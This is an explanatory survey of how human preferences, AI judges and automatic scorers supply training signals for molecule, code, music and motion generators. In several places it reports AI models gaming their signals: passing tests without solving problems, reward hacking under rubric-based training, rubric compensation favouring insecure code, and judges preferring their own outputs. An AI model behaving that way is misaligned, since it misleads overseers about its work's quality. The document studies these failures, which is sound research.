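If chemists' preferences are mostly common knowledge, a language model trained on the chemical literature might already share them. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, tested this as part of a benchmark called ChemBench. They gave leading models 1,000 of the MolSkill pairs and asked which compound they preferred. The models' answers often matched the chemists' choices no better than chance. Yet the best model correctly answered almost twice as many of the benchmark's other questions as the best human chemist did.

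This result is less bad than it sounds. The right answer to each question was one chemist's intuitive choice, and another chemist would have agreed with it perhaps two times in three. Most of the pairs came from the later batches, which were chosen because MolSkill's predictions for them were uncertain. MolSkill had only reached an AUROC of 0.60 after training on 1,000 labels, and the language models had no training on these labels. The chemists also saw drawings, while the models received each molecule as a string of characters.

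The tested models, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published the same test with current models, so we don't know whether they match chemists' choices any better.

*From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine past projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. The agent saw only part of the data, and either proposed molecules itself or ran a specialised generator. Four chemists then answered 28 blinded questions. In 12 of them, they saw one of the agent's proposals beside a similar compound from the real project and had to say which came from AI. In 11, they chose the best candidate for a stated goal, and in five they judged the agent's reasoning.

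No chemist could reliably identify the AI's molecules, and the chemists showed no preference for the real ones. They found the agent's reasoning plausible but incomplete. With 12 questions, a chemist needed at least ten right answers to be distinguishable from someone guessing, so the test could have missed a moderate ability to tell the AI's molecules from real ones. Even pooling all 48 answers leaves a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points.

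*The Chemical Imitation Game* (Moro, 2026) proposes this kind of test as a measure of progress in the field. The test measures whether an AI model can produce molecules that look like an expert's work, not whether it can predict which of two such molecules the expert would choose. A model could pass by staying close to the compounds it has seen, as the agent's proposals tended to do. So the 2026 result doesn't overturn the 2025 one.

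### Turning vague comments into objectives

Language models can also help chemists say what they want. A chemist who looks at a batch of generated molecules may just say that they should be better, and an engineer then has to turn this into a formula for the generator. *FRAGMENTA* (Suzuki and LaBarbera, 2025) gives the engineer's job to a group of AI agents. One rates each comment for clarity and novelty. If the comment is too vague, a second asks follow-up questions, for example about the target range for a property. A third adds the answer to a record of what the chemist has said, and a fourth writes it into the generator's objective as code.

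Two chemists in a cancer laboratory used the system over seven months, starting from 104 compounds known to be active. They judged success by docking scores, computer estimates of how well a molecule binds to its target. The system produced 13 molecules with favourable scores, compared with seven when a human engineer interpreted the comments. If each figure comes from about 100 molecules, as in the researchers' other experiments, a gap this size could easily be due to chance. A chemist working with the team also ranked the system's molecules first in a blinded review.

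In a separate experiment, a language model played the chemist for three other protein targets. On one target, its comments did slightly worse than simple accept-or-reject feedback. They had turned into standard rules for oral drugs, including a ban on charged molecules, although about 40% of the known active compounds for that target carried a charge. In one run, the share of molecules with good docking scores fell from 27% to 14% as the rules grew stricter. Docking is only a proxy, but a shared habit could have a similar effect if it got into an objective.

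Real chemists could cause the same problem. Follow-up questions push them towards criteria that are easy to quantify, and the chemists in the 2012 study named many criteria that seemed to have little effect on their choices. It would be sensible to check each new objective against a few dozen of the chemist's own pairwise choices before using it.

### Preference or outcome

The simplest argument for training on measured outcomes instead of preferences is that a drug's effect on a patient doesn't depend on whether a chemist liked the look of it. Chemists disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, and some of what they agree on may be habit. Measurements can correct their mistakes, but a model trained only on their choices will learn those mistakes too.

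One argument for using chemists' preferences is that at the beginning of a project there may be no measurements to learn from, yet somebody still has to decide what to make. Chemists also weigh things that no assay covers, such as whether a compound is patentable or fits the company's wider plans. Moro argues that no single objective yet captures all of these. Simple habits of judgement aren't necessarily bad, either. Kutchukian and colleagues point to research in which rules that ignore most of the information predicted better than a statistical model using all of it, though nobody has shown that this holds for choosing fragments.

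Training on outcomes also tends to mean training on predicted outcomes, because measuring thousands of generated molecules is impractical. Llompart and colleagues found that their agent met a project's goals when the model predicting the key property was reliable, and mostly failed when it wasn't. In one GSK project, the target solubility lay outside the range in the predictor's training data. Even the successes were only predicted, because nobody made the molecules. An unreliable predictor isn't obviously a better guide than an experienced chemist.

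Where a reliable measurement of a property exists, it should take precedence over the chemist's judgment of that property. Chemists' preferences are more useful for deciding which compounds to make first and for choosing between compounds that the measurements can't distinguish. Measurements and preferences should stay separate in the data, because a blended score would hide cases where chemists like a compound that tests badly.

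Rejected compounds usually produce no outcome, which is the hardest problem for either approach. As Lajiness and colleagues note, striking one compound off a list effectively removes similar ones as well. If the chemists were wrong, they never find out, and a model trained on their choices or on the measurements that followed has no data that would reveal the mistake. A company could get some of the missing outcomes by making and testing a few rejected compounds, picked at random from those that are safe and affordable to make. Ten such compounds would reveal little about a single project, but a large company could pool the results from its many projects.

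## Long code: judgements that take too much time and attention

Nobody can tell from a drawing whether a molecule will be safe in a patient, but a competent programmer can usually work out whether a program is good, given enough time. However, AI models now write code much faster than anyone can read it.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme example. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and used Anthropic's Claude to translate it into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner thought a small team would need a year to translate it. Under his supervision, dozens of copies of Claude did it in 11 days, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. The finished change added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, which guides to code review often treat as the upper limit for careful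 reading, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to read it.

Sumner relied on other checks instead. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks of the program's behaviour), and at least two AI reviewers examined each piece of new code. Sumner read samples of the output and, when something was wrong, changed the instructions that had produced it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the new version has had plenty of use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that Anthropic's coding product has run on it since June and that hardly anyone noticed the switch.

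Translated code is unusually easy to check because the old program defines what the new one should do. Most new code has no earlier program to compare it with, so somebody has to judge it.

### What developers can judge in eight minutes

Liu and colleagues asked developers to compare pairs of programs, which took 7.8 minutes per pair on average. Most of the comparisons had a known answer. They paired a program that passed thorough tests with one that failed them, a fast program with a slow one, and a program containing a security flaw with a repaired version. The majority verdict of three developers was right 84.9% of the time on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security.

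The security figure looks barely better than guessing, but that is partly because of the scoring. A verdict that the two programs were equal counted as half right, so developers who called every pair equal would have scored 50%. Taking the ties out gives a different picture:

| | Reported accuracy | Chose the better program | Tied or undecided | Chose the worse program | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
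| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

Developers hardly ever preferred the less secure program, but they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, although every pair contained a known difference. When comparing efficiency, they usually chose one program, and they picked the slower one about one time in five. Giving half credit for a tie fairly estimates how they would have done if forced to choose, but it doesn't distinguish missing a flaw from preferring it. A reward model trained on these ties would learn to ignore security flaws.

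Developers' confidence ratings would not have revealed the problem. None of them reported low confidence on any of the three questions. They reported very high confidence more often on security (19.2%) than on efficiency (11.3%), even though they scored lower on security. They may have been sure only that they had seen no difference. A developer can run a program to check whether it gives the right answer, but a security flaw that nobody has exploited produces no visible sign.

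More time might not have helped much either. Developers already spent about nine minutes on each efficiency or security pair, compared with 6.8 minutes on each correctness pair. They wrote in their notes that efficiency and security were hard to judge without specialist knowledge. So even for short programs, some of the difficulty comes from a lack of expertise.

Liu and colleagues also asked developers which of two programs they would use, a question with no known answer. They started from 309 programming tasks and ended up with 145 pairs on which the three developers didn't contradict each other, so more than half of the tasks produced no usable preference.

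### Fatigue and the length of a review

Developers probably judge the fiftieth program of the day less carefully than the first, but the evidence is weaker than the usual advice suggests. A popular rule for reviewers is to read no more than about 400 lines at a time and to stop after about an hour. This rule draws heavily on a study of some 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published in 2006 by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software.

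Reviewers in that study logged fewer defects per line when the change was longer. They may have been tired or hurried, or the long changes may have been mostly routine code with fewer defects to find. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knew how many defects each change contained.

Audio researchers assume that listeners get tired, and international standards for listening tests recommend short sessions with breaks. Short sessions and breaks are sensible for labelling code too, but we can't use the limits for listening tests to work out how many lines of code a person can read carefully, because listening for faint flaws in a recording is a different task.

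Newer studies mostly leave the question open. Liu and colleagues timed their developers, but their accuracy figures combine judgements made early and late in a session. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had people compare long factual answers, one of which contained planted errors. When people chose an answer, they picked the right one 77% of the time. The researchers suggest that time limits and fatigue may explain the misses, but they didn't test this.

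The time and money that a careful judgement takes are therefore fairly well measured, at least for short programs. There is less evidence about how many lines or minutes of review it takes before a reviewer stops being careful. A developer could measure this by planting known bugs at random points in a session and comparing how many of them reviewers catch early and late. To help separate the effect of length from that of hours worked, the developer could give some reviewers a 1,000-line change all at once and others the same change in five parts on different days.

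### What tests can settle

Tests can show whether a program returns the expected result for a given input, how long it takes and whether it crashes, without using up anyone's attention. They can't show whether the next developer will understand the code, whether its design is sensible or whether it belongs in the project.

Tests can be wrong too. Developers often take them from the change that originally fixed a problem, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that such tests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. Tests can also be too lenient, since they only cover what somebody thought to check. An AI model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

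The best evidence on how much tests miss comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI model writes a fix for each problem, and tests check whether it works. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 of these fixes, 265 of which had passed the tests, and say whether they would merge them into the project. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, and they weren't told which fixes came from AI models.

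The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though their own projects had once accepted them all. The problems were old and standards may have changed, but the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers thought the human fixes were 90% of the way to being acceptable.

METR treats this 68% as a ceiling on agreement and divides each AI model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, the adjusted score is 50%. Before this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 35 percentage points below the test scores. After it, the gap was about 24 points, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests. The ceiling is based on only 47 fixes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

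Some of the rejections were about code quality, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. In others, the fix broke something else or didn't solve the problem, which the tests should ideally have caught. The tests seem to have made the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid fix, less often. When maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those problems.

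AI models may be able to write acceptable code despite these results. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to the maintainers, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality.

The results also provide little evidence about long code, because the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR comparison used changes that averaged over 500 lines, but it covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the changes. Nobody seems to have run a larger, blinded study on changes of that length.

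### Experts who disagree about working code

Once both programs work, the choice between them depends more on taste. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts compare 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. The two programs in a pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect: the amount of commenting, the division into small functions, the use of computing time and memory, or readability. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option.

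Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. The gap was largest for commenting (1.93) and smallest for readability (1.49). Two people choosing at random from the six ratings would differ by 1.94 points on average, almost the same as the gap for commenting. The comparison is rough because real ratings weren't spread evenly, but it suggests that one expert's rating of the comments poorly predicts another's. For a program that generates Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version and the other two preferred the sparse one.

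The disagreement could be a divided preference, or the question may have left out something the experts needed to know. In a separate survey, 25 programmers said all four qualities depended on the project as well as on personal habit. A script someone will run once needs fewer comments than code a team will maintain for ten years. The experts were asked what they would choose in their daily work, so each may have imagined a different project. Showing them the same pairs with a description of the project would show how much disagreement remains. METR's maintainers had an advantage because they knew exactly which project the code was for.

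The experts also worked quickly, judging about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds. That is enough time to see whether a program has many comments but rarely enough to trace what it does. On computing time and memory, where one program had a measurable advantage, the experts still differed by 1.67 points. One expert thought the less efficient program was acceptable in principle and said the deciding factor was the other program's better comments.

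Mokhova and colleagues then tested whether AI models' preferences were coherent. A model first chose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that matched them. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini chose the program that matched its preferred description only 25% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did so 90% of the time, but only because it tended to pick the option in the same position in both questions. When the researchers swapped the order, its choices followed the position rather than the program.

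On the rating task, gpt-5-mini used each of the six ratings about as often as the experts did, but its ratings of individual pairs differed from the experts' average by 1.85 points. A scorer can therefore learn how often people want more comments without learning which programs they want them in.

### Critics that point out bugs

An AI model can make a long review more manageable by reading the code first and pointing out possible faults. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for the people who labelled its training data. Contractors inserted bugs into programs so that the researchers knew what the critic should find. On naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false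 alarms.

Since then, AI critics have moved from labelling into everyday programming. Sumner's AI reviewers received only the proposed change, not the reasoning of the model that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One found that the new code called another part of the program to close a connection, then freed memory that part was still using. The code compiled and looked plausible, and a tired person could easily have missed the fault.

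Successes like this can't show how much a critic misses. To measure this, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced 174 known bugs back to the changes that introduced them and had AI reviewers examine those changes. The best reviewers found about a third of the bugs, and nearly half of the most serious ones. When GPT-5-mini made a second pass to look for what it had missed, its detection rate rose from 23% to 34%. The study had no human comparison group, but the projects had accepted all of these changes, so every bug had already got past whoever reviewed the change. Most of the AI reviewers also couldn't run the code.

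False alarms are much harder to count. Three AI judges sorted the reviewers' comments into those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. For GPT-5-mini's comments after its second pass, one judge classed 2.5% as noise and another 58%. Their estimates of how often the model had found the known bug ranged only from 28% to 37%.

People also disagree about how to sort the comments. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into the same categories, pairs of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. Choosing evenly at random would give 33% agreement. One comment labelled as noise warned that a change wouldn't work on very old versions of Python, which would have been useful to developers on a project that still supported those versions.

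A reviewer who trusts the critic too much may accept its false alarms or, more dangerously, assume that any code it hasn't flagged is fine. Suppose a change contains 100 bugs, of which the critic finds 33 and a careful reviewer working alone would find 40. If the two tend to miss different bugs, together they will find about 60. If the reviewer checks only the places the critic has flagged, they will find at most 33, fewer than the reviewer would have found alone.

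It is less clear how often reviewers defer like this. Findeis and colleagues cite research in which an assertive tone influenced people's judgements of whether an answer was true, and AI-written critiques often sound very confident. A simple safeguard is to record the reviewer's verdict before showing the critique, then let them revise it. Planting a few false critiques would show how often reviewers change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

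### Judges that run the code

An AI judge can also gather evidence before it chooses. Findeis and colleagues built one that runs code or searches the web when it decides this would help, then uses the results to compare two answers. They tested it on 310 hard programming problems, each with a correct solution written by a person and a faulty one written by GPT-4. Ordinary AI judges chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing, perhaps because they favoured code that resembled their own. One judge chose correctly 38% of the time without tools and 72% of the time when it could run the code.

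Tools helped less when the judge was already accurate. Searching the web raised one simple judge's accuracy on long factual answers from 63% to 81%, but a judge with more detailed instructions improved only from 78% to 80%. On easy programming problems, where the better judges were already right more than 97% of the time, running the code lowered accuracy by up to 9%. In a sample of 30 errors, the judge had picked the wrong tool in nine, and in 18 it would have been wrong with or without tools. These experiments used models that are now old, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

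*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to larger codebases. Its judge reads a proposed change, runs the tests, studies the logs and sometimes writes further checks. On 113 attempts to fix real problems, the judge agreed with the team's annotations 95.6% of the time. The team also examined 371 cases where the judge and an ordinary test script disagreed, and sided with the judge in 98.6% of them. Some scripts had rejected valid alternatives, others had stopped working, and others had passed superficial fixes. The sample left out every case where the judge and the script agreed, so 98.6% is not the scripts' overall error rate.

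The judge had a large advantage because it could compare each attempt with the official fix. When the team removed the official fixes, the judge's scores from reading the code rose by 18.4 percentage points, which made them much too high. A developer labelling new code has no official fix to supply, but could write down in advance what the change must do, including the awkward cases. This would give the judge something to check against and take far less time than reading the finished code. Whether it would restore the lost accuracy is untested, and the maintainer would still have to decide whether the project wants the change.

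## AI judges and automatic scorers as substitutes for human labels

Guan and colleagues' coding judge was accurate when it could see the official fix and far too generous when it couldn't. Other substitutes for human labels are limited in the same way, because a score can only reflect the information that went into it. The common proxy scorers get theirs from five kinds of source:

| Proxy scorer | Source of its information | What it can measure | What it misses |
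|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between collections, such as FID | A set of recordings | Whether a generator's output resembles the recordings overall | Which of two outputs is better |
| Hand-written rule | The person who wrote it | One fault, such as sliding feet | Anything its author overlooked or couldn't express |
| Computed property, such as docking or drug-likeness | Physics, or a formula fitted to known drugs | One quantity, cheaply and repeatably | Whether that quantity matters here |
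| Model borrowed from another task | Matched examples, such as motions with captions | Whether an output fits its description | Qualities that captions rarely mention |
| General AI judge | Its training data and its instructions | Anything a person can ask about in words | Details it can't perceive, and standards nobody has written down |

MotionCritic isn't in the table because it learned from human labels. Overall, it predicted people's choices better than the hand-written rules did.

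### Distances between collections

FID and its musical counterpart, FAD, both start with an encoder, a network that turns each clip into a list of numbers. They then compare the generated clips with a reference set:

$$d = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2\left(\Sigma_g^{1/2}\,\Sigma_r\,\Sigma_g^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_r$ are the averages for the generated and reference clips, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_r$ describe how the numbers vary around those averages. The distance is zero when $\mu_g = \mu_r$ and $\Sigma_g = \Sigma_r$.

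FID can't score a single clip reduced to one list of numbers, because the formula needs a spread. It also doesn't measure whether clips match the requests. A generator could produce a jump whenever it was asked for a walk, and vice versa, without changing its FID, as long as the two requests were equally common.

*DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer et al., 2025) describes two ways to train a music generator on Fréchet audio distance (FAD). In one, the model generates two songs for each caption, and the songs are split into two batches with one song per caption. The batch closer to the reference music is the winner. An algorithm then goes through the captions one at a time, swapping the two songs between batches and keeping the swap only if it brings the winning batch closer to the reference music. The final batches give each caption a winning and a losing song.

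The other way is to cut a song into short pieces, treat the pieces as a small collection and measure its distance from the whole reference set. This gives each song its own score, but it also pushes every song towards the same target. The variety of the output fell by 17.7% on average, compared with 3.2% with whole-batch scoring.

They tested two of their trained models with 21 raters, who heard pairs of five-second clips, one from the original generator and one from a trained version. The model trained on per-song FAD won 61.0% of its 420 comparisons, although its training used no human preference labels. A model trained on a scorer that had learned from 2,301 human ratings won 60.2%, or three fewer comparisons, so the two did about equally well.

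The improvement over the original generator is probably real, since the researchers put the lower limit of the win rate at about 57%. But their calculation treats all 420 answers as independent, even though each rater gave 20 of them. Five seconds is also too short to judge a melody's development or a song's structure.

People still influenced the result by making and choosing the reference music. The successful model used a large licensed collection of instrumental tracks. With a smaller, less consistent collection, the learned scorer gave the trained model's songs the higher score only 51% of the time, down from 78%. The choice of encoder also mattered. Training on whole-batch FAD with one encoder improved FAD in 70.5% of test samples when computed with that encoder, but in only 1% when computed with another.

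### Computed properties

Software can calculate many properties of a molecule, such as how drug-like it looks (QED) or how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water (logP), in a fraction of a second. A developer could turn these values into preference pairs, but each pair would record only which molecule was better, not how much better.

Chennakesavalu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Transformers with Continuous Feedback via Energy Rank Alignment*, keep the size of the difference. Their method gives each molecule an energy $U$, which is lower for better molecules, and converts the energies of a pair into a target probability:

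$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[U(B) - U(A)]\big)$$

The generator then learns to produce A and B in those proportions. Suppose A has a QED of 0.9 and B has 0.8, and the energy is the negative logarithm of QED. A's target share is 53% with $\beta = 1$ and 76% with $\beta = 10$. DPO would use only the fact that A won, and could keep widening the gap between them.

The method reliably moved the generator towards the chosen property, including high predicted activity against two proteins. However, nobody made the molecules, and the training did not account for whether a chemist could. The researchers also note that the method needs a reward they can compute, while evaluating binding strength takes substantial resources and gives noisy results. A less noisy score would not help if it measured the wrong property.

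### MoDiPO and labels from a caption matcher

*MoDiPO* (Pappa, Collorone and colleagues, 2024) ranks generated movements with a text–motion retrieval model, which is designed to find movements that match a typed description. The model learns from captioned recordings to place movements and text in one mathematical space, with each movement near its own caption. The closer a generated movement is to its description in that space, the higher it ranks.

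For each description, the researchers produced $K$ motions from each of two generators, MLD and MDM, and ranked all $2K$ by how well they fitted the text. If $K$ were 4, the eight motions would give 28 possible preference pairs. The best approach was to draw the winner from the top half of the ranking and the loser from the bottom half, instead of always using the best and worst motions. The researchers then trained a generator on these pseudo-labels with DPO.

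They tried two rankers. One was TMR, a model built for retrieval, and the other was a pair of encoders that Guo and colleagues had built to evaluate motion generators. The results for MLD were:

| | FID | Correct description among the three closest |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.459 | 75.5% |
| Trained on TMR's rankings | 0.303 | 75.8% |
| Trained on the Guo encoders' rankings | 0.281 | 75.3% |

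The paper reports the fall from 0.459 to 0.281 as a 39% improvement. MDM improved much less, by 10% with TMR and 3% with the Guo encoders. MLD did better, with a lower FID, when it trained only on its own motions than when it trained on a mix of both generators' motions.

The labels measure how well a motion matches its text, but the automatic measure of text match barely changed, while resemblance to recorded motion improved. One possible reason is that garbled movements fit any description badly, so ranking by text match removes them. Part of the gain could also be circular, since researchers usually compute FID on this dataset with the Guo encoders. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because TMR, a separate network, still produced a 34% improvement.

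Pappa and colleagues didn't ask people to judge either the labels or the finished motions. They show pictures of a few examples but concede that movement is hard to judge from them. A lower FID doesn't make up for the missing human judgments, because FID measures how closely generated motion matches the recordings, and people sometimes prefer the generated motion.

### AToM and a judge that looks at frames

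Han, Wu and colleagues (*AToM*, 2024) replaced the caption matcher with GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that accepts images. They wanted to catch errors in the events of a motion, such as a missing jump or three steps instead of two. GPT-4 wrote 5,276 descriptions by joining short actions, and a generator called MotionGPT made six to ten motions for each.

GPT-4V couldn't read the motion data directly, so the researchers rendered each motion as a video and showed the judge every eighth frame as a separate image. Separate images worked better than a single picture with all the frames in it or with the poses overlaid. But the judge can't see a stutter that starts and ends between two sampled frames.

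The judge scored each motion on one of three questions:

- For completeness, it gave 5 if every described action appeared and 0 otherwise.
- For order, it gave 5 for three actions in the right order and 4 for the wrong order, with lower scores for missing actions.
- For repetition, it gave 3 for the right action the right number of times, 2 for the wrong number, and 1 for the wrong action.

Two motions for the same description became a preference pair if their scores differed by enough, which produced about 80,000 pairs.

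The researchers checked GPT-4V against people on 2,216 human-labelled pairs from InstructMotion. GPT-4V chose the same motion as the person 69.8% of the time, and the Guo encoders did so 66.1% of the time. MoDiPO had not checked the Guo encoders against people. If the 66.1% rate carries over to MoDiPO's motions, about a third of the encoders' labels contradict what a person would have said. Nobody has published how often two people agree on these pairs, so we can't tell how close either scorer comes to the agreement ceiling.

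The check also differed from training, because GPT-4V picked the better of two motions in the check, while the training labels came from scoring motions one at a time on events. Nobody compared those event scores with human scores.

Fifty people compared the finished model's motions with MotionGPT's and preferred the finished model's 84% of the time for completeness, 74% for order and 70% for repetition. They were told to judge these qualities specifically, so the test shows that the model learned to follow descriptions better, not that its movements look more natural.

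Much of this does not show up in the automatic scores. On descriptions that test completeness, where people saw the largest improvement, FID got worse (from 0.34 to 0.40) and the share of motions whose own description was the closest match stayed at 16%. Han and colleagues also report that about 2,000 machine-labelled pairs worked better than larger numbers, perhaps because the extra labels were noisy. That finding is hard to interpret because they measured it with the same automatic scores.

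### How to question a language model about molecules

Language models can judge molecules from text, and the form of the question affects the cost and quality of the answer. *LLM-to-Flow Distillation* (De Santi, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) compared four forms with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The models scored each candidate from 1 to 100, ranked a whole list, sorted candidates into positive, negative and "abstain", or compared two at a time. The candidates were small molecules, crystals and peptides (short chains of amino acids), each with a property that software could calculate but that was hidden from the models.

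The scores were unreliable as numbers, since a 30-point gap between two candidates often didn't match the real gap. But the order they implied was right more often than chance, as were the answers to the other three questions. Direct comparison was not clearly more accurate, and it takes far more questions. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 questions, while sorting them into positive and negative takes one pass through the list. If the model marks 20 as positive and 30 as negative, pairing each positive with each negative yields 600 preference pairs.

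Sorting gives no preference when two candidates have the same label or the model abstains, so it skips many of the close calls that a direct comparison has to make. This is fine for producing training data, because a developer can discard the doubtful pairs, but it may inflate sorting's measured accuracy relative to direct comparison.

The researchers used sorting to train generators. A language model first set an easy goal that some of the current candidates met, sorted the candidates, and set a harder goal once the generator had improved. This helped with requests that the generator almost never met by chance. For one very specific ring structure, the generator produced no match in 38,500 attempts before training, but produced one within six rounds of training.

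For anticancer peptides, the average score from an independent predictor rose from 26% to 54%. A rival method that directly optimised a different predictor scored 100% on that predictor but only 36% on the independent one. These scores are all computer predictions. The language model's goals specified the familiar features of positive charge and water-repelling segments, and the independent predictor presumably learned from published peptides that often share them. Both could reflect the same assumptions from the literature, and only a laboratory test would reveal this.

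Mirza and colleagues found that language models matched chemists' choices no better than chance. De Santi and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they asked about calculable properties, which have a right answer, while the chemists' choices were gut reactions. De Santi and colleagues also used models that were about two years newer.

### Turning an expert's standard into a checklist

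An AI judge needs to know what to look for, and a rubric supplies this as a list of items to check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 items, each with a weight $w_j$. An AI judge then marks each item as met ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

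$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Items about avoiding a known mistake had 0.9.

In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. The model trained this way scored highest, with 35.9% on a set of health conversations, compared with 23.9% for a model whose judge had no rubric. Rubrics written by doctors did about as well (34.8%), while rubrics written without a reference answer did worse (32.0%). A fixed list of general items, such as "the response is concise", also did worse in the main experiments because it did not cover what each question needed. The benchmark scores answers with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics.

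Adding up rubric items has a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. Suppose a rubric for a program has one essential item (no security hole) with a weight of 1, three important items weighted 0.7 each and two optional items weighted 0.3 each. A program with a security hole that meets every other item scores 73%. A secure program that misses one important item and both optional ones scores 65%, so training would favour the insecure program. One remedy is to group items and give credit for a group only if the program meets every item in it.

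Researchers disagree about how far to split a standard into separate criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for judging one criterion at a time, because an overall verdict doesn't reveal which criterion decided it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that splitting too finely weakens the signal, and that rubric items that follow the request too literally teach a model to do the same. It gives the example of the request "improve my Spanish", for which a literal rubric would reward beginner vocabulary lists whatever the user's level.

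A rubric can also leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a fairly accurate judge, then had stronger AI models compare it with the original. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. The judges without the rubric were also AI models, so this doesn't prove that people would agree.

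Adding an item about false claims could fix that rubric. A tacit criterion is harder to add because nobody can write the missing item. In a rubric for judging a walk, an item such as "the walk looks natural" leaves the judge to supply the standard. More specific items, such as "the feet don't slide", cover only the faults that people can name, and nobody can say how much weight each one deserves. That is probably why combining formulas for such faults worked much less well than training MotionCritic on people's choices.

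Experts may not notice what a rubric leaves out, so testing the rubric is better than asking its author whether it is complete. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a suitable test. Experts rank outputs that weren't used to write the rubric, and the rubric is used in training only if its scores put those outputs in the same order. If several attempts at a rubric fail this test, the developer should train on the experts' choices directly.

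### Position, length and self-preference

AI judges often favour an option because of where it appears. To counter this, De Santi and colleagues had the model sort every candidate twice, with the list in a different order, and used only the labels that matched. For pairwise comparisons, a developer can swap the two outputs and record a tie if the verdict changes.

Swapping the order of two outputs doesn't correct a judge's preference for the longer one. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on preference pairs tend to rely on length and formatting. Rubrics don't necessarily solve this, since a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. A simple check is to measure how often the judge agrees with people on pairs where they preferred the shorter output.

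Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour outputs that resemble its own. It is mainly a risk for code, where the same language model may be both generator and judge, and less of a risk for motion or molecules from a specialised generator. To limit self-preference, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges from three companies. A panel reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but models trained on much of the same text may share some preferences.

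### When a judge can know more than its raters

An AI judge can outperform the people it replaces when the question has an objective answer and the judge has evidence that they lack. For example, it can run a program, read all of a long code change without getting tired, or recall an obscure reaction that a chemist has never come across. Reference answers also help because they give the judge more evidence.

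An AI judge may have learned from a great deal of writing about music, which could help it predict which songs the average listener will like. But the average is a poor guide to one person's taste, so without information about that person, a better judge would only be better at predicting common opinion.

Judging molecules falls between these cases. A language model may know more than a given chemist about whether a compound will dissolve, because chemists have measured and published the solubility of many compounds. But if it rejects a compound for looking unfamiliar, it is probably repeating a habit from the same literature.

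An AI judge's rate of agreement with experts doesn't show whether it is accurate or copies their mistakes. Suppose experts compare pairs of compounds and choose the wrong one 20% of the time. A judge that is always right will agree with them on 80% of pairs, while one that copies all their mistakes will agree on 100%. The pairs where the judge and the experts disagree are the informative ones, and a company could make and test both compounds in a sample of those pairs.

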